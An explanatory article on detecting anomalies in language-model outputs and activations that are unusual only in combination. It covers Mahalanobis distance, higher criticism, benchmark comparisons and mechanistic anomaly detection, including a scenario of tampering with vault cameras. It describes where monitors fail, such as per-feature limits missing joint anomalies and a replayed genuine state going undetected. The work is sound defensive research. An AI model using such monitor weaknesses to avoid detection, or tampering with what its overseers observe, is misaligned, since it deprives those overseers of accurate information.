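# Detecting AI outputs and activations that are unusual only in combination

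## What it means to be unusual only in combination

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the cases in a body of data that differ from most of the others. Statisticians use it to find faulty measurements and data points that belong to a different population. AI researchers apply it to the text a language model produces and to the numbers the model computes while producing it. The simplest detector sets a limit on each measurement and flags any value outside it, so it can miss a case whose values are each ordinary but rarely occur together. For example, a twenty-word reply is ordinary for a chatbot, and so is a request for a long mathematical proof, but a twenty-word reply to such a request is rare. A case like this is a joint-only anomaly. To catch it, a detector needs a joint score, which is a single number that measures how unusual the whole combination of values is.

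### Features and the reference sample

A detector works on numbers, so each output first has to be converted into a list of features. A feature is any number that can be measured on a single output or a single forward pass, which is the computation a language model performs to read some text and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some features come from the text itself, such as its length or a separate classifier's toxicity score.

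Other features come from inside the model. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers and hold a vector of numbers for every token at each layer. This vector is the activation at that layer and token position. It equals the vector at the layer below plus the outputs of two components, an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). An activation usually has thousands of coordinates, and each can serve as a feature. The token position matters a good deal. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction mainly reflected whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token of the fixed template text that follows it mainly reflected whether the model went on to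 refuse.

A single coordinate of an activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent an activation using a few active units out of many and then rebuild the activation from those few. These units are called SAE latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for one thing. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes LinguaLens, a 2025 system that uses SAEs to split activations into latents for features of word formation, syntax and pragmatics.

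The detector also needs a reference sample of cases, presumed mostly normal, from which it learns what is usual. This assumption matters because anomalies in the sample can distort the estimate of normality until they no longer stand out. Statisticians call this masking.

### Means, covariances and the Mahalanobis distance

A feature's mean over the reference sample gives its centre, and its variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, gives its spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Subtracting the mean from a value and dividing by the standard deviation gives its z-score, the number of standard deviations between the value and the mean. A feature rescaled this way is standardised, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the classical rule as flagging any value whose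 z-score exceeds about 2.5 in either direction. A detector with separate thresholds applies a rule of this type to each feature without regard to the others.

Two features can also vary together. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the features tend to be high together and low together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a square table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.

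The most common joint score builds on that table. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, having started from the problem of comparing skulls by their measurements. In its squared form it reads

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of feature values for the case, and μ is the list of reference means, so x − μ is how far the case deviates on each feature. The raised T turns that column of deviations into a row, so that the product is a single number. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and multiplying by it serves the same purpose as the division in a z-score. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (x − μ)² divided by the variance, which is the squared z-score. With several uncorrelated features, it becomes the sum of their squared z-scores. When features are correlated, the inverse shrinks deviations along directions in which the reference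 cases vary a lot and magnifies deviations along directions in which they hardly vary.

Rousseeuw and Hubert take the square root and use D itself, the Mahalanobis distance, but much software returns D², including the standard functions in R and Matlab (*Statistical analysis of periodic data in neuroscience*, 2021). A reader who sees a "distance" of 45 should therefore check whether it is D or D².

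All points with the same D lie on an ellipse around the mean, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two features. If the features jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several dimensions), D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. Rousseeuw and Hubert use this distribution to set the cut-off for D² at the value below which 97.5% of normal cases should fall, which is 7.4 for two features.

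### A worked example with two features

Two features of a chat model's activations can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The first, "recognises harmful content", is high when the activation resembles those that harmful requests produce. The second, "tends to refuse", is high when the activation resembles those that precede a refusal. Both features are standardised, and they correlate at 0.9 in the reference sample, roughly what one would hope for in a model that refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones.

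Σ then has 1 in both diagonal places and 0.9 in the other two. Its inverse has 1/0.19 = 5.26 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 = −4.74 elsewhere, where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². Writing h for the first feature and r for the second, and multiplying out, gives

D² = (h² − 1.8hr + r²) / 0.19

When h is 1.5 and r is −1.5, the model's activations show fairly clear signs that the content is harmful and that no refusal is coming. The score is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. When both features are 2.5, the score is (6.25 − 11.25 + 6.25) / 0.19 = 6.6.

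| Case (h, r) | Limits at 2 standard deviations | D² | Joint cut-off at 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −1.5) | no alarm | 45 | alarm |
| (2.5, 2.5) | alarm | 6.6 | no alarm |

The two methods disagree on both cases. A value of 1.5 is unremarkable on its own, since about 13% of cases under a bell curve lie at least that far from the mean. A value of 2.5 is much rarer, at about 1.2%, but a case with h at 2.5 should also have a high r, and this one does.

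The reason is clearer when D² is written as h² plus a second term, the squared distance, in standard deviations, between r and the value expected from h. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected r is 0.9 times h, with a standard deviation of 0.44 (the square root of 0.19). In the first case the expected r is 1.35 and the actual r is −1.5, a difference of 2.85, or about 6.5 standard deviations. This difference contributes 42.75 of the total D² of 45. In the second case the expected r is 2.25 and the actual r is 2.5, so the difference contributes only 0.3.

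If the two features did not correlate at all, the first case would score 4.5 and the second 12.5, and the joint score would agree with the separate limits about both. So the whole disagreement comes from the correlation. (Under a strict normal distribution a D² of 45 or more would turn up about once in six billion cases. Nobody should believe that figure for real activations, whose extremes need not follow a bell curve, but the ranking of the two cases doesn't depend on it.)

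Something close to this example occurs in Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Zhao and colleagues gave each instruction a harmfulness score by measuring how closely its activation aligned with the average activation for harmful instructions, subtracting the same measure for harmless ones, and averaging the result over all layers. They built a refusal score in the same way from refused and accepted instructions. The two scores generally rose and fell together, but they diverged when the model responded wrongly. Harmless instructions that it refused had low harmfulness scores, and many harmful instructions that it accepted still had positive ones, as in the (1.5, −1.5) case.

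That is evidence that such combinations occur, but it doesn't show how rare they are in ordinary use, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately sampled from each category. They also did not compute a joint score. Their safeguard, Latent Guard, uses only the harmfulness score and treats any positive value as harmful. It correctly classified 93.9% of the accepted harmful instructions on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. A single well-chosen feature can therefore catch some of these cases, provided the designer already knows which failure to look for.

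### "Joint-only" is relative to the list of features

Suppose the detector's designer had added a third feature, h − r. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.45. The case (1.5, −1.5) has a difference of 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean, so any sensible limit on this one feature would catch it. The same activation is therefore a joint-only anomaly with respect to the list {h, r} but an ordinary outlier with respect to {h − r}.

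The 6.7 is the square root of 45, and this is not a coincidence. The Mahalanobis distance D of a case always equals the largest absolute z-score that the case reaches on any weighted sum of the features. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a related measure, the Stahel-Donoho outlyingness, which explicitly searches every direction through the data for the one in which the point looks most extreme. It uses medians in place of means so that outliers in the data distort the result less. So whenever a case has a large D, a separate threshold on some weighted sum of the features would have worked. One can guess which sum to use when there are two features, but not when there are several thousand, and the covariance matrix is then needed to find it.

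Leaving out a feature can also hide an unusual combination, because a joint score can only find combinations among the features someone chose to measure. If we remove r from the list, the first case becomes a value of 1.5 on a single feature, which no score could distinguish from thousands of normal ones.

### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector flags any case whose score exceeds a set threshold. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases it flags, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalies it flags. In the two-feature example, the threshold of 7.4 was chosen to give an FPR of 2.5%, assuming the features follow a normal distribution. The TPR can't be calculated from that assumption because it depends on what the anomalies look like. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

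Researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds) to compare scores before choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. In another invented example, four normal cases have D² values of 0.5, 1.8, 3.1 and 6.6, and two anomalies have values of 5.2 and 45. The anomaly at 45 scores higher than all four normal cases and the one at 5.2 scores higher than three, so the anomaly scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs and the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. At the cut-off of 7.4, the same detector has an FPR of zero and a TPR of one half.

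### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that a combination of values is rare relative to a reference sample, but a rare combination isn't necessarily harmful. For example, D² is 45 for both the first case and its mirror image, (−1.5, 1.5). The first could be a harmful request that the model is about to fulfil, while the mirror image could be a harmless request that it is about to refuse, which would only be a nuisance. Even the first case could be innocent, such as a historian asking about a poisoning or a translator working on a violent novel.

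Rousseeuw and Hubert make the same point about statistics in general. In their example, a table of body and brain weights for 28 animal species, three dinosaurs stand apart because they combine heavy bodies with small brains. The dinosaurs belong to a different population and aren't errors. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points before considering whether to delete them.

The worry with AI models is that harmless novelty will constantly set off alarms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a robber attacks with tiny robots and the system defeats them with tiny robots of its own, the diamond is safe, but the episode resembles nothing in the reference data. The researcher suspects that even a somewhat different type of drill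 might trigger a false alarm, while others at ARC expected it to take something more outlandish. The researcher doubts that this disagreement has much content, since there is no working algorithm to test.

If the detector flags nothing, that is also weak evidence that the model is behaving well. If the model often gave bad advice throughout the reference sample and still does, bad advice counts as normal and scores low.

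### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The vault example comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which named the research problem that much of the work on activations addresses. A model predicts what security cameras will show. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it would predict the same picture if someone were going to tamper with the cameras. The computation behind the prediction should differ between the two cases, so mechanistic anomaly detection learns a model's usual internal behaviour on trusted inputs and flags departures from it. In ARC's framing, a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. No human has to understand the mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) want the detector only to flag that an unusual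 mechanism is active, so that the case can be examined more closely. What counts as an "anomalous mechanism" remains a matter of intuition. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) wrote that the field had no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem.

The Mahalanobis distance is a crude but workable substitute for a definition of "unusual only in combination". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran trusted prompts through a model, computed the mean and covariance matrix of the activations at each layer, and scored new prompts by their Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The results ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance, depending on the task. They also tried SAE latents as features.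 A mechanistic anomaly isn't always unusual only in combination, because an unusual mechanism may push a single coordinate far outside its normal range, where a threshold on that coordinate would detect it. The joint score improves on separate thresholds when the mechanism keeps every coordinate within its normal range and changes only the relations between them.

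## Separate thresholds compared with one joint score

Separate thresholds are easier to use than a joint score because they don't require a covariance matrix and you can see immediately which feature caused an alarm. A joint score is therefore worth the extra trouble only if, at the same false-alarm rate, it catches anomalies that separate thresholds miss. Sometimes it catches far more anomalies than separate thresholds do, but it can also catch considerably fewer.

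### The cost of many limits

Consider an invented detector with 100 independent features, each following a bell curve, and a limit on each that flags 1% of normal cases. A normal case stays within all 100 limits with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the detector flags the other 63%. To bring the overall FPR down to 1%, the designer has to cut each feature's own rate to about 0.01%, which moves the limits from 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment a Bonferroni correction. (If the features are jointly normal, correlations between them can only lower the overall rate. Limits at 3.9 then remain safe but may be stricter than necessary.)

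The simplest joint score for this detector is the sum of the 100 squared z-scores, which equals D² when the features are independent. The score averages 100 for normal cases and exceeds 135.8 in 1% of them. The table compares the true positive rates of separate thresholds and the joint score on four invented anomalies, with the overall false positive rate set to 1% for both.

| Anomaly | Sum of squared shifts | TPR, separate thresholds | TPR, sum of squares |
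|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features shifted by 1 standard deviation | 100 | 18% | 99.8% |
| 10 features shifted by 2.5 | 62.5 | 58% | 90% |
| 4 features shifted by 3 | 36 | 57% | 49% |
| 1 feature shifted by 5 | 25 | 87% | 26% |

With the sum of squares, the chance of an alarm depends only on the total in the second column. It reaches 50% when that total is about 37, whether one feature has shifted by 6.1 or all 100 have shifted by 0.6. With separate thresholds, it reaches 50% when a single feature has shifted by 3.9, which adds only 15 to the total. Separate thresholds are therefore better when an anomaly shifts one or two features a lot, and the sum of squares is better when it shifts many features slightly. The total that the sum of squares needs also grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, which is a serious disadvantage when there are thousands of them.

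A designer who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect can run both methods, each with an FPR of 0.5%. This moves the limits to 4.06 standard deviations and the cut-off for the sum to 140.2. The combined detector still catches at least 99.6% of the anomalies in the first row and at least 83% of those in the last, with an overall FPR of no more than 1%. That seems a small loss in detection for covering both cases.

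### Higher criticism: a few weak signals among many

Some anomalies shift only a small share of the features, each by too little to cross a strict threshold. Because so few features shift, their sum barely changes either. Higher criticism is a test for such anomalies. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the test to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

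Tukey's statistic compares the share of significant tests with the share that chance would produce:

HC = √n × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here n is the number of tests. The psychologist's result gives an HC of −0.44, while Tukey suggested treating values of 2 or more as evidence that not all the results are due to chance. In an anomaly detector, each test checks one feature of a single case. If 25 out of 1,000 independent features lie outside their 1% limits, when 10 would be expected by chance, HC is 4.8, even if none of the 25 is remarkable by itself.

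Donoho and Jin's version computes this value at every level α up to some maximum and keeps the largest result, so the designer doesn't have to guess how far out to look. When the shifts are fairly small, the best place to look is at twice the size of the shift, because normal features become rare faster than shifted ones that far out.

Donoho and Jin analysed a model in which n independent features include a share n^(−β) that have all shifted by √(2r ln n) standard deviations. A larger β means fewer shifted features, and a larger r means bigger shifts. As n grows, higher criticism detects the anomaly reliably whenever

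- r > β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

No test can do better, including one that knows β and r in advance. A test based on the most extreme feature, which is what separate thresholds amount to, needs the second condition over the whole range, and this is the more demanding of the two when β is below ¾. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and so resembles the sum of squares, fails throughout the range at shifts of this size. (A p-value is the probability that a normal case would produce a value at least as extreme.)

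With 10,000 features, β = ½ corresponds to 100 shifted features and β = ¾ to 10. This suggests that pooling the evidence is roughly the best choice when an anomaly is likely to shift more than about 100 features, higher criticism when it shifts 10 to 100, and separate thresholds when it shifts fewer than 10. In the middle range, higher criticism is only modestly better than separate thresholds. If 40 features have shifted, the formulas give a required shift of 1.36 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.58 for separate thresholds.

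Those figures describe a limit that real detectors may be far from reaching. Donoho and Jin calculated that, for one weak signal just inside the detectable region, the expected excess at the best level would still be below the usual maximum from pure noise with ten billion tests. They also found that the smallest p-value often produces a large HC by chance, and recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n in samples of moderate size.

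The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for activations, whose coordinates are usually correlated. When many features move together, a normal case can easily have 25 of them outside their limits. Statisticians have since developed an "innovated" higher criticism for correlated noise, cited in the review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014). A designer using the original version would at least need to set its cut-off from the scores of real normal cases.

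### Pooling and dependence are different gains

The 100 features in the table above were uncorrelated, so all of the joint score's advantage in the first row came from adding up weak evidence. In the earlier two-feature example of harmfulness and refusal, the advantage came entirely from the correlation. These two gains are easy to confuse because replacing separate thresholds with the Mahalanobis distance introduces both at once.

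Suppose now that every pair of the 100 features has a correlation of 0.5, so the features tend to rise and fall together. One anomaly raises all 100 by 1 standard deviation. A second raises 50 of them by 1 and lowers the other 50 by 1. The squared shifts add up to 100 in both cases, but the first anomaly follows the usual pattern and the second breaks it. Each shift's contribution to D² is this total divided by the variance of the data in the direction of the shift, which is about 2 (100/50.5) for the first anomaly and 200 (100/0.5) for the second.

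At a false positive rate of 1%, the Mahalanobis distance detects practically every anomaly of the second kind, which violates the usual relations, but only about 1.5% of the first kind, which goes further than usual in a common direction. The sum of squared z-scores, which ignores the correlations, detects about 3% of the second kind and 12% of the first. Taking account of dependence therefore greatly increases sensitivity to the second kind but reduces it for the first.

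Testers can measure the two gains by comparing three methods at the same FPR: separate thresholds, the sum of squared z-scores, and the full Mahalanobis distance. The difference between the first two shows the effect of pooling, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of using the correlations. Without the sum of squared z-scores, the comparison can't show that an anomaly was unusual only in combination.

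### The Mahalanobis distance as a search over projections

A linear projection is a weighted sum of the features, with the weights in a list w. For a case x, the projection deviates from its mean by wᵀ(x − μ), and its variance over the reference sample is wᵀΣw. Its absolute z-score is therefore

|z(w)| = |wᵀ(x − μ)| / √(wᵀΣw)

To prove that D is the largest value of |z(w)| for any w, let Σ^(1/2) be the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, and define u = Σ^(1/2)w and v = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The numerator of |z(w)| is then |uᵀv| and the denominator is the length of u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |uᵀv| is at most the length of u times the length of v, so |z(w)| is at most the length of v. That length is D, because vᵀv = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = D². |z(w)| equals D when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹(x − μ), because u and v are then parallel.

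This last expression gives the weights of the projection on which a given case looks most unusual. For the case (1.5, −1.5) in the two-feature example, the weights are proportional to (1, −1), which gives the feature h − r again.

Searching every direction raises the threshold needed for a given FPR, because normal cases also look unusual in some direction. With 100 features, an FPR of 1% requires a limit of 11.7 on D, but only 2.6 on a single projection chosen in advance. If an anomaly shifts the activations by 5 standard deviations along a known direction, a threshold on that projection detects it 99% of the time. The Mahalanobis distance detects it 26% of the time, the same as for the single shifted feature in the table.

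A linear probe is a projection of this kind, trained on labelled activations to separate two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the anomalies differ from normal cases by an average shift δ, the projection that separates them best has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. But the probe can't detect a departure that leaves its projection unchanged, and it can score the opposite departure as especially normal. A one-sided probe trained to flag (1.5, −1.5) gives its lowest scores to cases like (−1.5, 1.5), whereas D gives both the same score.

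Picking directions at random is not a good substitute for either approach. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares twelve detectors on embeddings, which are vectors that a trained network computes to represent an image or a text. LODA, a detector that combines scores from random projections, had the worst average rank. On one set of news articles, LODA reached an AUROC of 0.64, while a detector based on the distance to a case's nearest neighbours reached 0.85.

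### Removing the dependence on purpose

A direct test of joint scores needs anomalies whose features have normal distributions individually but not jointly. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) describes a way to make them. It relies on the fact that one can write the joint density of several continuous features as a product:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

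Each fᵢ is the density of one feature, and each Fᵢ is its cumulative distribution, the share of cases at or below a given value. The last factor, c, is the copula, which describes all the dependence between features. The method fits these parts to normal data, using a "vine" of two-feature copulas to model c, and then sets c to 1. Samples from the altered model have the original distribution on every feature but no dependence between features.

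*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to create "dependency anomalies". The benchmark covers 30 detectors and 57 datasets. Three of the detectors, HBOS, COPOD and ECOD, treat each feature independently. HBOS scores a value by its rarity in a histogram of that feature, while COPOD and ECOD measure how far it lies in the tail of the feature's distribution. All three then add up the scores across features, so they combine evidence from all the features but ignore the dependence between them.

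Dependency anomalies should have the same average summed score as normal cases, because the average of a sum depends only on the distribution of each feature. Only the spread of the scores can differ, and the anomalies' scores can vary less, so that fewer of them exceed a high threshold. In the extreme case where two features are almost identical in normal cases, both values are high or neither is, while the anomalies rarely have two high values at once. A sum-of-squares threshold that flags 1% of the normal cases then flags only 0.13% of the anomalies.

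The two detectors that ranked highest on dependency anomalies in Han and colleagues' experiment compare whole cases. KNN, which came first, measures the distance from a case to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. LOF (local outlier factor), which came second, compares the density of cases around a case with the density around its neighbours. Most of the detectors that learned from labelled anomalies did worse than KNN, even though they had more information. Han and colleagues suggest that a partial set of labelled examples doesn't capture all the ways such anomalies can differ. Dependency anomalies also have the same mean as normal cases, so a linear probe has no average shift to learn.

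Some of these anomalies are not strictly joint-only, because a generated case can exceed the limit on some feature by chance, just as a normal one can. Separate thresholds can even have some success when many features are strongly correlated in normal cases. Normal cases then tend to exceed all their limits together or none of them. A generated case with independent features is more likely to exceed at least one, because it has a separate chance of exceeding each limit.

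Results on the benchmark's real datasets are much more mixed, and no unsupervised detector was statistically better than all the others. The six datasets below show the range of AUROC values.

| Dataset | HBOS | COPOD | ECOD | KNN | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour cells (breastw) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Fetal heart recordings (cardio) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
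| Letter images (letter) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Spoken vowels (vowels) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| News articles (Agnews) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Newsgroup posts (20news) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

On the two medical datasets, the detectors that ignore dependence are the best of the five, presumably because disease pushes individual measurements out of their normal range. On letters and vowels, they do much worse than KNN and LOF. The last two rows are the closest to language-model activations because their features are embeddings from BERT, an early language model. The anomalies in these rows are texts on a different topic. KNN and LOF do better on both, but neither detects the anomalies well.

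The table doesn't prove that dependence explains the differences, since KNN and LOF can also find cases that fall in a gap between clusters. Using a joint method also isn't enough on its own, since PCA, which is built on the covariance matrix, scored 0.50 on letters. Newer work, including *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), still cites the finding in *ADBench* (2022) that no unsupervised detector is reliable across datasets and anomaly types.

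### When the whole state looks normal

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes a state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) inserted faults into simulated runs of such agents and compared each anomalous score with the score at the same timestep in a matching run without the fault. Two of the faults show where a joint score helps and where it stops helping. The study's main comparison excludes both faults because neither met its criteria in all six environments.

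The "correlation break" shuffles the values of some state coordinates over time, so each shuffled coordinate keeps its distribution but loses its relation to the others. In the five environments that qualified, the Mahalanobis distance of the state had AUROCs from 0.60 in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, to 0.91 with a simulated humanoid. CUSUM, a detector that adds up each coordinate's deviations separately and reports the largest total, had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.48, worse than guessing. This is probably because shuffling breaks up the long runs of high or low values that make these totals grow in normal operation.

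Scoring coordinates separately can still work. DEXTER, another detector in the study, scores each coordinate alone but uses features that describe how it changes over a window of time. It reached 0.89 in LunarLander, far above the Mahalanobis distance, because the shuffling also destroys the order of the values. In Breakout, a simple video game, the Mahalanobis distance did better, reaching 0.90 compared with 0.67 for DEXTER.

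The second fault, "observation delay", replaces each state with the real state from up to ten steps earlier, so every combination of coordinates is one that occurred in normal operation. The Mahalanobis distance performed at chance in both environments that qualified (0.50 in LunarLander and 0.48 in Breakout). Other rules that score one state at a time are unlikely to do much better, because each state is genuine.

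The delay disturbs the relation between the state, the action and the next state. In LunarLander, a detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action reached 0.73, the best result there. Mittag and colleagues also computed a Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together, which raised the AUROC in Breakout from 0.48 to 0.62. Part of that gain may come from averaging the score over 20 steps and correcting it for the stage of the run, which they did for this version but not for the plain one.

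## Choosing and preparing the features

As the observation delay showed, no scoring rule can detect a broken relation if one of the quantities involved is missing from its features. But every irrelevant feature adds noise to the score, so measuring everything isn't a good solution.

The earlier case with h = 1.5 and r = −1.5 shows how much irrelevant features can weaken detection. It scores 45 on its two features, well above the cut-off of 9.2 for an FPR of 1%. If the designer adds 768 independent features unrelated to the anomaly, the cut-off for the same FPR rises to 864. The case now scores 45 plus a contribution from the new features that averages 768 and has a standard deviation of about 39, so it sets off an alarm only about one time in ten.

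### A feature vector for outputs

Consider a chatbot that can also call tools, such as a web search. A first list of features for its replies might look like this:

| Feature | Difficulty | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | a few replies are extremely long | take the logarithm |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | noisier in short replies | standardise within bands of length |
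| Toxicity score from a classifier | nearly all values are close to 0 | convert to log-odds |
| Number of tool calls | mostly 0 | use a separate reference sample for replies with calls |
| Share of tool calls that failed | undefined if there were none | treat as missing |
| Similarity between request and reply | depends on the embedding | check the embedding first |

The log-probability measures how predictable the text was under the model that wrote it. The list also needs features of the request, such as its length and type. Without them, a twenty-word answer to a request for a long proof looks like any other short reply.

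A z-score can miss unusually low values of a right-skewed feature because it uses the same standard deviation in both directions. Suppose the median reply has 200 tokens and the natural logarithm of the length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The raw lengths then have a mean of 330 and a standard deviation of 432. A reply of 2,000 tokens has a z-score of 3.9, but one of 20 tokens has a z-score of only −0.7, and even an empty reply would look normal. After taking logarithms, the z-scores of the two replies are 2.3 and −2.3. For classifier scores, log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), separate values near 0 or 1 that are almost identical on the raw scale. For example, 0.001 becomes −6.9 and 0.02 becomes −3.9.

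Counts that are nearly always zero are harder to handle. If 2% of replies call a tool once and the rest never do, the standard deviation is 0.14 and every reply with a tool call has a z-score of 7. One reply in fifty would then set off an alarm. No transformation helps, because the feature has only two values. Replies with tool calls therefore need their own reference sample.

For other awkward features, a designer can convert each value to its percentile in the reference sample, then convert that percentile to the matching z-score on a bell curve. Each feature then follows a bell curve on its own, so the joint score only has to model the dependence between features. However, with 10,000 reference cases, no value can get a z-score above about 3.7, however extreme it is, so the designer should keep separate limits on the raw values.

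Careless handling of missing values can create false joint anomalies. Suppose h is 2 and r is missing. Filling in the mean of r, which is 0, gives D² = 4/0.19 = 21, far above the cut-off of 7.4. Filling in the value expected from h, which is 1.8, gives a D² of 4, the same as h gives on its own. The appropriate cut-off is then 5.0, the one for a single feature. If values tend to go missing for a reason, such as a classifier timing out on strange text, their absence is evidence too and should be recorded as a separate feature.

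A sentence embedding captures the subject of a text, but it usually has hundreds of coordinates. It's often better to reduce it to one or two relevant numbers, such as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the request and the reply (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors), which should be low when the reply ignores the question. Whether cosine similarity works well depends on the embedding. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen text encoders. On the ten encoders that spread their variance fairly evenly, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. On the other nine, where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, comparing the rank order of the coordinates worked better. (With 768 coordinates, an even share would be 0.13%.)

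Most encoders trained to compare sentences passed this check and most plain language models failed it, but there were exceptions in both groups. So it makes sense to compute the share for each encoder being considered rather than rely on how it was trained. Parupudi tested sentence similarity, not anomaly detection, but any detector based on cosine distances would face the same problem.

### Which layer and which tokens

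Most of the evidence about which layers to use comes from image classifiers and from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs from a different source than the training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) scored several layers of an image classifier separately. The final layer was best at detecting one set of pictures of unfamiliar objects, while earlier layers were better at detecting surface textures and artificially corrupted photos. A designer who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like therefore can't know which layer is best. An equal average of all the layers' scores did about as well as more elaborate weightings, and it beat the final layer alone on every dataset. However, adding layers sometimes worsened the results of a different score, a variant of the Mahalanobis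 distance.

For language models, the designer also has to choose which token positions to read activations from. Zhao and colleagues found representations of harmfulness and refusal at different positions, so a detector that uses both features has to read activations from both positions.

Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose which ones to use, but it can dilute a brief anomaly. Suppose tokens are independent and 5 out of 200 shift by 4 standard deviations in a known direction. At a false positive rate of 1%, a threshold on the average detects this 18% of the time, while a threshold on the highest token detects it 98% of the time. If all 200 tokens shift by 0.3 standard deviations instead, the average detects it 97% of the time and the highest token only 3%. Averages also vary more in short texts. The average over 25 independent tokens has four times the standard deviation of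 the average over 400, so a detector that ignores length will tend to flag short replies.

### Coordinates, latents and attributions

Raw coordinates keep all the information in the layer, but SAE latents are easier to interpret, and selecting only some of them reduces the number of features. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, though, and the latents don't show anomalies in the part it misses. Adding the size of the reconstruction error as a feature keeps some of that information. Latents are also zero most of the time, so they have the same problem as the rare tool calls.

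Karmacharya and colleagues get around this by using cosine similarity. Their method, SAID, trains an SAE on each of several layers, compares an image's latents with the average latents of the class that the classifier predicts, and averages the similarities over the layers. On a vision transformer, SAID reached an average AUROC of 0.924 on images of unfamiliar kinds, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance. At an FPR of 5%, SAID missed 26% of the anomalies, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 35%. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID roughly matched the best existing method.

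It isn't clear how much of this is due to the SAEs. The baselines used only the final layer, and adding the intermediate layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector even more than it improved SAID, although SAID still did better overall. The latents do help with explanation. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model name each latent from the images that activated it most, then judge whether the names of the active latents fitted new images. The names fitted normal images more often than anomalous ones. All of these results are for images.

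Attribution features measure how much a component affects the answer, which its activation alone doesn't show. A common estimate for component i is

(aᵢ − āᵢ) × ∂y/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the component's value, āᵢ is its reference mean, and y is a measure of the answer, such as the log-odds of the chosen token. The derivative gives the change in y per unit change in aᵢ, so the product estimates how much y would change if the component returned to its mean. A component that is far from its mean but doesn't affect the answer gets an attribution of zero. These features suit mechanistic anomaly detection, but they require a backward pass through the network, and the estimate is poor when y doesn't change in proportion to aᵢ.

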